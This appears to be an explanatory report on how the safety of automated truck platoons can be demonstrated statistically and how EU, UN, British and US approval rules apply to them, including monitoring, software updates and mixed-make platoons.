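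Three trucks that drive 100 miles together cover 300 truck-miles, but they meet the same weather, road works and traffic. If most serious faults affect the whole platoon, those miles are closer to 100 independent miles than to 300. If three-truck platoons covered 300 million truck-miles without a fatal crash, that would show only that such crashes happen fewer than three times per 100 million miles of platoon travel. Each of those crashes could involve all three trucks.

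### Changes to software and partners

The formula assumes a constant rate, but developers keep changing their trucks to change that rate. Aurora's second fleet has a new truck model, sensors, computer and software. Strictly speaking, the miles driven by the old trucks can't be used to estimate the rate for the new ones.

Suppose a fleet of 200 trucks gets a major software update every three months and the mileage count restarts each time. The trucks cover about 11 million miles between updates, which is too few to establish a rate below about 27 per 100 million miles. Expanding the fleet faster helps, but an error in the new software can then recur across more trucks.

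Resetting the count of test miles to zero after a software change is often too strict. An update to the map display should not affect the brakes, and a developer who can prove that the braking software is unchanged may reasonably keep the test miles already driven with it. Changes to perception are harder to isolate, because a network retrained to recognise road works may become worse at recognising something else. The developer can rerun old recordings through the new software to look for such losses, although a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the truck had behaved differently.

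The mileage is also split among different pairings of trucks. The 70 kinds of truck assumed earlier form 4,900 ordered pairs. If 300 million miles were spread evenly over these pairs, each would have about 61,000 miles, enough to show only that its rate is below one fatal crash per 20,000 miles. In real traffic, common pairs would accumulate many miles, while rare pairs would have almost none.

At a short gap, the choice of partner makes a large difference, so a manufacturer should not combine the miles of all pairs. Miles driven with the vehicle with weaker brakes in front, for example, should not count as evidence for the opposite order.

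### Near misses and hard braking

Fatal crashes are too rare to guide development, so developers also need to count less serious events, such as a gap that falls below the calculated safe distance, a radio outage long enough to require ACC, or a stop in a live lane. If developers count 44 such events in 440,000 miles, or one every 10,000 miles, the true average for that distance probably lies between 32 and 59. That range is narrow enough to show whether an update has made a large difference.

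Estimating a crash rate from near misses requires knowing what share of such events end in a crash, which depends heavily on the gap between vehicles. A sudden stop by the vehicle ahead may be harmless at a gap of 1.5 s but cause a collision at 0.3 s, so using the share for single trucks would make a close platoon look much safer than it is.

Records from single trucks can still show how often a platoon would have to brake hard. Suppose the trucks make one full emergency stop every 100,000 miles. Suppose also that in one such stop out of 1,000, a follower's brakes are too weak for the chosen gap. The two together give

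1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or one collision per 100 million miles. The first figure can come from ordinary freight runs, and the second from a test track. By the same rule of three, 3,000 emergency stops without a collision would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. That is a large test programme, but it is far more practical than driving 300 million miles.

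The calculation works only if the stops on the track resemble those on the road. Rain makes emergency stops more likely and can increase the difference between two trucks' brakes, so multiplying averages for all weather would underestimate the risk. The developer would have to estimate both figures separately for wet and dry roads, for different loads and for each order of trucks. Three thousand stops on dry asphalt with new tyres would provide little evidence of how a half-loaded follower with worn tyres brakes in the rain.

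Near-miss counts can mislead if the definition of a near miss changes. A developer who raises the threshold for "hard braking" will record fewer events without making the trucks safer. Software may also reduce the count by leaving longer gaps in normal traffic while handling emergencies no better. To compare software releases, the developer has to fix the definitions in advance and keep the original measurements so that someone else can repeat the count.

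## What approval rules require before and after deployment

Before a driverless truck goes on sale in the European Union, an authority decides whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. In the United States, the manufacturer makes that decision, and an authority can intervene later if the truck turns out to be unsafe.

### Type approval and self-certification

For European type approval, the manufacturer gives a national authority documents and sample vehicles. A technical service carries out or witnesses tests, and the authority issues a certificate covering every vehicle built to the same design. Each country still sets its own traffic rules, including how closely trucks may follow one another.

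American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve a truck before sale, but it can test trucks afterwards and order a recall. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates how haulage companies operate their trucks.

European and American rules were both developed for human drivers. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an automated driving system has been able to meet that requirement if national law allows it. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that American operating rules also assume a person behind the wheel. It is therefore unclear how rules on driver qualifications, working hours and roadside inspections apply to an empty cab.

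### Exemptions for platoons

According to CORDIS, driverless following trucks do not fit current European law. The ENSEMBLE project concluded that the rules on following distance, driver alertness, and driving and rest times would have to change.

*Recommendations for Future Regulatory Framework for Truck Platooning Implementation* (Lafuente, Luján and colleagues, 2018) points out that short gaps were generally illegal for trucks under manual control. Belgium and Germany, for example, set a minimum of 50 m between heavy trucks on motorways. At 80 km/h this is a time gap of 2.25 s, so even ENSEMBLE's supervised gap of 1.5 s, or 33 m, is too short there without an exemption. The project nevertheless describes its version with a driver in every truck as fitting current legislation.

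A vehicle with an empty cab cannot satisfy a rule that requires an alert driver. Even the EU's legal definition of platooning refers to drivers. The definition, from a 2019 regulation quoted in *V2 Report on mutual recognition* (Luján, Saa and colleagues, 2022), describes vehicles that adapt to the leader "with little to no action from the drivers".

*Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (European Parliament and Council, 2006) requires drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. A lead driver could finish most of ENSEMBLE's planned routes, which take up to about four hours, without reaching that limit. The rule matters more if a second driver travels in a following truck and wants the journey to count as rest.

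The European project COMBINE proposes flexible driving and rest times even for drivers who use platooning only as a support function, and *Platooning roadmap* (2017) lists flexible driving time as a possible incentive. Both proposals are hard to reconcile with the simulator studies, because a driver who still serves as the backup needs to be rested, and drivers in those studies became sleepier when the automation did the driving.

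Until the law changes, manufacturers depend on exemptions. A member state can provisionally approve a new technology that conflicts with the approval rules, but only for its own territory. An approval authorised by the European Commission can be limited to 36 months or to a set number of vehicles. For test drives, manufacturers apply to national authorities, whose conditions vary widely. Luján and colleagues collected these conditions from companies and official procedures.

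| Country | Conditions for tests on public roads |
|---|---|
| Germany (EDDI trial) | Specially trained drivers with five years' experience; clear sight and more than 5 °C; a wider gap on a damp road; evaluation by a third party |
| France (planned A63 trial) | Gap of at least 15 or 20 m in the first phase; no heavy rain, fog or snow |
| Italy | 3,000 km on a test track first |
| Netherlands | Risk analysis; track tests of normal operation and of the main risks; exemption for up to one year |
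| Spain | No track test if drivers remain responsible; track tests for higher automation, with a driver able to take control on board or remotely |

These conditions made the trials safer but limited what anyone could learn from them. Because the EDDI trucks platooned only above 5 °C, their 35,000 test kilometres provide almost no evidence about ice. An exemption also does not always mean that the authority has judged the system safe. For ENSEMBLE's demonstration in September 2021, the Spanish authority asked for no test results because a driver was responsible for each truck. The project had carried out track tests and a hazard analysis voluntarily.

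### The EU regulation on automated driving systems

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to show that an automated truck poses no greater risk than a manually driven one in a comparable service. The manufacturer must analyse the hazards, explain how the design controls them and support the explanation with test results. This amounts to a safety case, although the regulation's term is "safety concept". The approval authority spot-checks the argument, then chooses tests to examine particular points. It cannot rely on computer simulation alone.

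The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to find and correct safety problems throughout the product's life. The certificate lasts at most three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the manufacturer can also lose the approval of the trucks.

#### Limits of the operating domain

An approved system must recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. The regulation lists rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road among the conditions to recognise. It does not list road grip or the quality of a radio link, two of the conditions that matter most when the gap between vehicles is short. The manufacturer sets the limits and could add both conditions, because the list is open-ended.

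A truck that reaches the edge of its ODD must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop, so how a manufacturer sets these limits has a large effect on a platoon. If the ODD covered only close following with a working radio, every radio failure would force a truck to stop. A manufacturer would do better to include ACC driving at a longer gap in the ODD. The regulation permits such reduced modes after a fault if the manufacturer states when each one applies and what its limits are.

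#### How the rules fit a following truck

One required test resembles platooning. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision when the vehicle it is following brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. However, the vehicle ahead is a car, motorcycle or bicycle target rather than a truck that signals its braking by radio. With radar alone, a following truck needs a 20 m gap at 90 km/h. It could pass the test at that gap without anyone examining how it behaves 7.5 m behind another truck. The authority may, but need not, add tests for other situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

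It is also unclear whether ENSEMBLE's following truck would count as fully automated. The regulation requires the system to perform the entire driving task, including responding to traffic signs, whereas ENSEMBLE leaves much of this to the lead driver. Under the regulation, on-board and remote operators may not drive, so a lead driver who sets the speed for the trucks behind does not clearly fit either role. A manufacturer could argue that the follower obeys traffic rules by itself within an ODD where every traffic light transmits its state. No authority is known to have ruled on that argument.

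Vehicles that can also be driven manually may change to fully automated driving only at a standstill. Two trucks with drivers that met on the motorway would therefore have to stop before the rear one could switch to driverless mode.

#### Reporting and software updates

After approval, the manufacturer must collect data from its vehicles and report problems. The deadline depends on the event.

| Event | Report due |
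|---|---|
| Collision with an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | Without delay |
| Driving outside the ODD, or failure to reach a safe stop when necessary | Within one month if the manufacturer needs to remedy it, and in the annual report |
| Communication problems, where safety depends on the connection | In the annual report |
| Maintenance and repair problems | In the annual report |

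An authority could wait up to a year to learn of a recurring radio fault in a platoon, unless the fault also caused a serious collision or took a truck outside its operational design domain (ODD).

The annual figures can also hide a problem that occurs with only one type of partner, because manufacturers report them as totals per hour or kilometre for each vehicle type. Suppose one type of following truck has 10 dangerous events in 10 million km, or one per million kilometres. If five of them happened in the 100,000 km driven behind one make, the rate behind that make is 50 per million kilometres. The authority may request the underlying data, but the average gives it little reason to.

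The manufacturer must comply with UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, which requires a process for checking whether an update affects an approved function. The approved software carries an identification number, which changes if an update alters a function covered by the approval. Records of collisions and failures must also identify the software in use at the time.

#### Progress on platoons

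The Commission had expected platooning rules much earlier. Luján and colleagues reproduce a timetable under which requirements would apply to new truck types from July 2022, but the same report still lists platooning as "to be regulated". The regulation adopted in August 2022 omitted the data format that trucks of different makes would need.

EU law has since moved faster on automated parking than on platoons. The EU has limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit first for vehicles that park themselves. It adds detailed requirements and tests for these vehicles, but no equivalent for platoons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) covers automated valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited numbers.

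### UN, British and American rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and covers trucks as well as cars and buses (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 because the period for objections is still running.

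The companion Global Technical Regulation is open to countries with other systems, including the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers, so each country has to implement it through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the companion text requires a safety management system, a safety case, validation through simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring and reporting after release. UN News adds that the safety management system must be audited and must cover the system's whole life cycle. Under earlier UN guidelines, an automated system should recognise the limits of its ODD and respond when it leaves them. Software updates fall under Regulation No. 156, as in the EU. The published summaries of the two UN texts describe requirements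 for individual vehicles and do not mention platoons.

The draft rules required an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This benchmark is hard to apply to a platoon, because no careful driver would follow 0.3 s behind a truck. An authority could compare the crash rates of platoons and careful drivers, but it could not use a careful driver's following distance as the standard for a close platoon.

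Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard of safety, and its main contribution is to establish who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives while it is authorised, including after software updates. Journeys without a responsible person on board also need a licensed operator. The authorisation states the places and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself, much like an ODD. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

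The Act leaves the requirements for safety-case evidence, safety management and reporting largely to later regulations, and it has no separate scheme for platoons. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help prepare for the introduction of automated vehicles in Britain.

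American federal rules contain fewer specific demands. On 3 September 2026, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that sets priorities up to 2030, including safety standards for automated driving and easier travel between states. Lockridge notes that the strategy does not change any regulations or give driverless trucks general permission to operate nationwide. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration was still drafting proposed rules on operating, inspecting, repairing and maintaining automated trucks. The department was still working on the changes in late October, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

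The strategy does not require manufacturers to submit a safety case, run a safety management system or have an operational design domain (ODD) approved. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects, including software defects, and in 2021 the federal safety agency ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The states set most rules on following distance, and some, such as Georgia and Texas, have made exceptions for platoons.

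### Monitoring over months and checks within moments

In-service monitoring is easily confused with runtime certification because both use data from trucks on the road. Suppose the radio delay between two trucks rises above 300 ms whenever they pass under a certain bridge. A runtime certificate that allows a short gap only when the delay is below 300 ms becomes invalid at once, and the follower starts to widen the gap, with no authority involved at that moment.

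In-service monitoring uses records from many such journeys. If the manufacturer finds that the delay occurs at hundreds of bridges, it may change the radio software, or the authority may restrict the approval. These changes help later journeys but come too late for the truck under the bridge. Records are also needed to correct the runtime certificate's 300 ms limit, because the certificate cannot detect that the limit is wrong. If trucks have near misses at delays of only 200 ms, engineers have to find this in the records and change the limit.

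The EU regulation and the UN rules require in-service monitoring, and the British Act provides for it. Neither these laws nor any American federal rule requires a runtime certificate. The EU regulation comes closest, because an approved system must check that it is within its ODD and monitor itself for faults while driving. This requires a runtime monitor, but the truck does not have to evaluate a formal safety argument or obtain guarantees from the truck ahead.

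A manufacturer could still use a runtime certificate under the EU regulation. The manufacturer would describe each permitted gap and its conditions in the approval documents, and the truck would then select among modes that the authority had already examined.

Under the new parking rules, a vehicle that only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue without a minimal risk manoeuvre if the system then confirms that it is still inside. No such provision exists for platoons, where it would be useful because brief radio losses are common. A parking vehicle drives at 30 km/h or less and can safely pause while it checks, but a follower at a short gap would have to widen the gap before checking.

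### Two makes in one platoon

Suppose a truck of make A, with a driver, meets a driverless truck of make B on a European motorway, and truck B is to start following truck A at a distance of 7.5 m.

No European procedure certifies two trucks as a pair, even if an authority has approved each type. Truck A's approval may not cover the accuracy of its radio messages, since A is an ordinary truck with a driver. Truck B's manufacturer can document what B needs from a partner but cannot require other manufacturers to provide it. B's manufacturer would therefore have to test each partner, agree on guarantees with the other manufacturers, or limit short gaps to its own trucks. Peloton's control centre approved each pair of trucks in its system, but that was a company's decision rather than a certification.

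#### Wrong data

Now suppose A reports a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s² but can actually reach 6 m/s². B can brake at 5 m/s², so a 7.5 m gap appears more than sufficient. As in the earlier example of a follower with weaker brakes, B actually needs 15.4 m at 90 km/h, so at 7.5 m it hits A if A brakes fully.

For approval purposes, most of the responsibility would probably fall on make B. The EU regulation requires its manufacturer to show that the automated truck is free from unreasonable risk, and to consider lost connections and problems with external systems. The parking rules are more explicit. They make the manufacturer alone responsible for meeting the requirements, whatever third parties are involved, and require external information to be available, compatible and secure. Applied to a platoon, they would make B's manufacturer responsible for its decision to trust A. They would still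 leave a gap, because a message that arrives on time, in the right format and from a genuine sender can contain the wrong braking limit.

Compensation is covered separately by a new EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If defects in two trucks from different manufacturers caused an injury, the injured person could claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the two would then have to divide the cost.

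The required records may not help them much. The EU regulation requires an automated truck to record events such as collisions, failures and emergency manoeuvres, but does not list the V2V messages it receives. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within one second, so two trucks' records could disagree by two seconds. That is longer than the 1.7 s in which a truck that fails to respond can hit the one ahead at a 0.3 s gap, so the records might not show whether A sent its warning before or after it braked. Truck A, as an ordinary truck, may not need an event recorder, because the EU timetable required them for new truck types from January 2026 but for all newly registered trucks only from 2029.

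#### An update to one truck

A software update can make correct data wrong. If A's braking was limited to 5 m/s² and a new version of its brake software allows 6 m/s², B's safety case may no longer hold, even though B has not changed. A's manufacturer must check whether the update affects A's own approval, but the EU regulation does not require it to tell the manufacturers of trucks that might drive behind A.

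A could send its software version by radio, and B could accept only versions that its manufacturer has checked. If B received an unknown version, it would have to keep the worst-case gap of about 41 m. A harmless update to A's map display could then prevent close platooning until B's manufacturer had reviewed it.

A guarantee such as "brakes at no more than 5 m/s²" avoids this problem, because it can stay the same through many software versions. After each update, A's manufacturer would either confirm that the guarantee still held or withdraw it. B's safety case would depend on the guarantee, so it would not have to be revised for every update. Someone would have to check the manufacturer's confirmation, but current law does not assign that task to anyone.

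### Views on what should come next

Regulators have concentrated on common rules for single vehicles. The responsible UN body argues that these rules prevent differences between countries and give manufacturers clarity. GlobalAutoRegs records a lighter reliance on fixed tests, which could help platoons because a developer would not have to wait for a standard test of every gap. Much would then depend on how well the authority could judge a safety argument that relies on another company's truck.

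Manufacturers want approvals that work across borders with less paperwork. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVRS Session 13* describes a proposal to give authorities in other territories at least 30 days' notice before an approval covers their territory. OICA, which represents vehicle makers, and CLEPA, which represents suppliers, opposed compulsory notice but would support sharing documents on safe operation and lists of the territories whose rules the vehicle meets. Early notice would give the authority in a country with a 50 m rule time to spot the conflict before a platoon crosses the border.

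Luján and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's test permits, or that the EU write a common procedure. They would accept starting with mature functions, such as ENSEMBLE's version of platooning with a driver in every truck. This would make agreement quicker, but it would delay the driverless version, which is the one with a business case.

Motoring organisations are more concerned about who is responsible for a failure. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA calls for responsibility, liability and the limits of automated systems to remain clear, and points out that a technically capable vehicle is not enough if people do not know how to use it safely.

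Safety researchers disagree about how much an authority can decide in advance. The ConSerts approach relies on approval of every variant before release. Müller calls for practical tests of every conceivable situation, which is a much stricter requirement for trucks of different makes.

The parking amendment could be a practical model for a compromise, because it adds definitions, limits and tests for one use without rewriting the whole regulation. A similar annex for platoons could state which guarantees a lead truck must give, how accurate they must be, and who checks them after an update. It could also require an emergency-stop test in which a loaded truck follows a nearly empty truck of another make, since the existing braking test uses only a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle.
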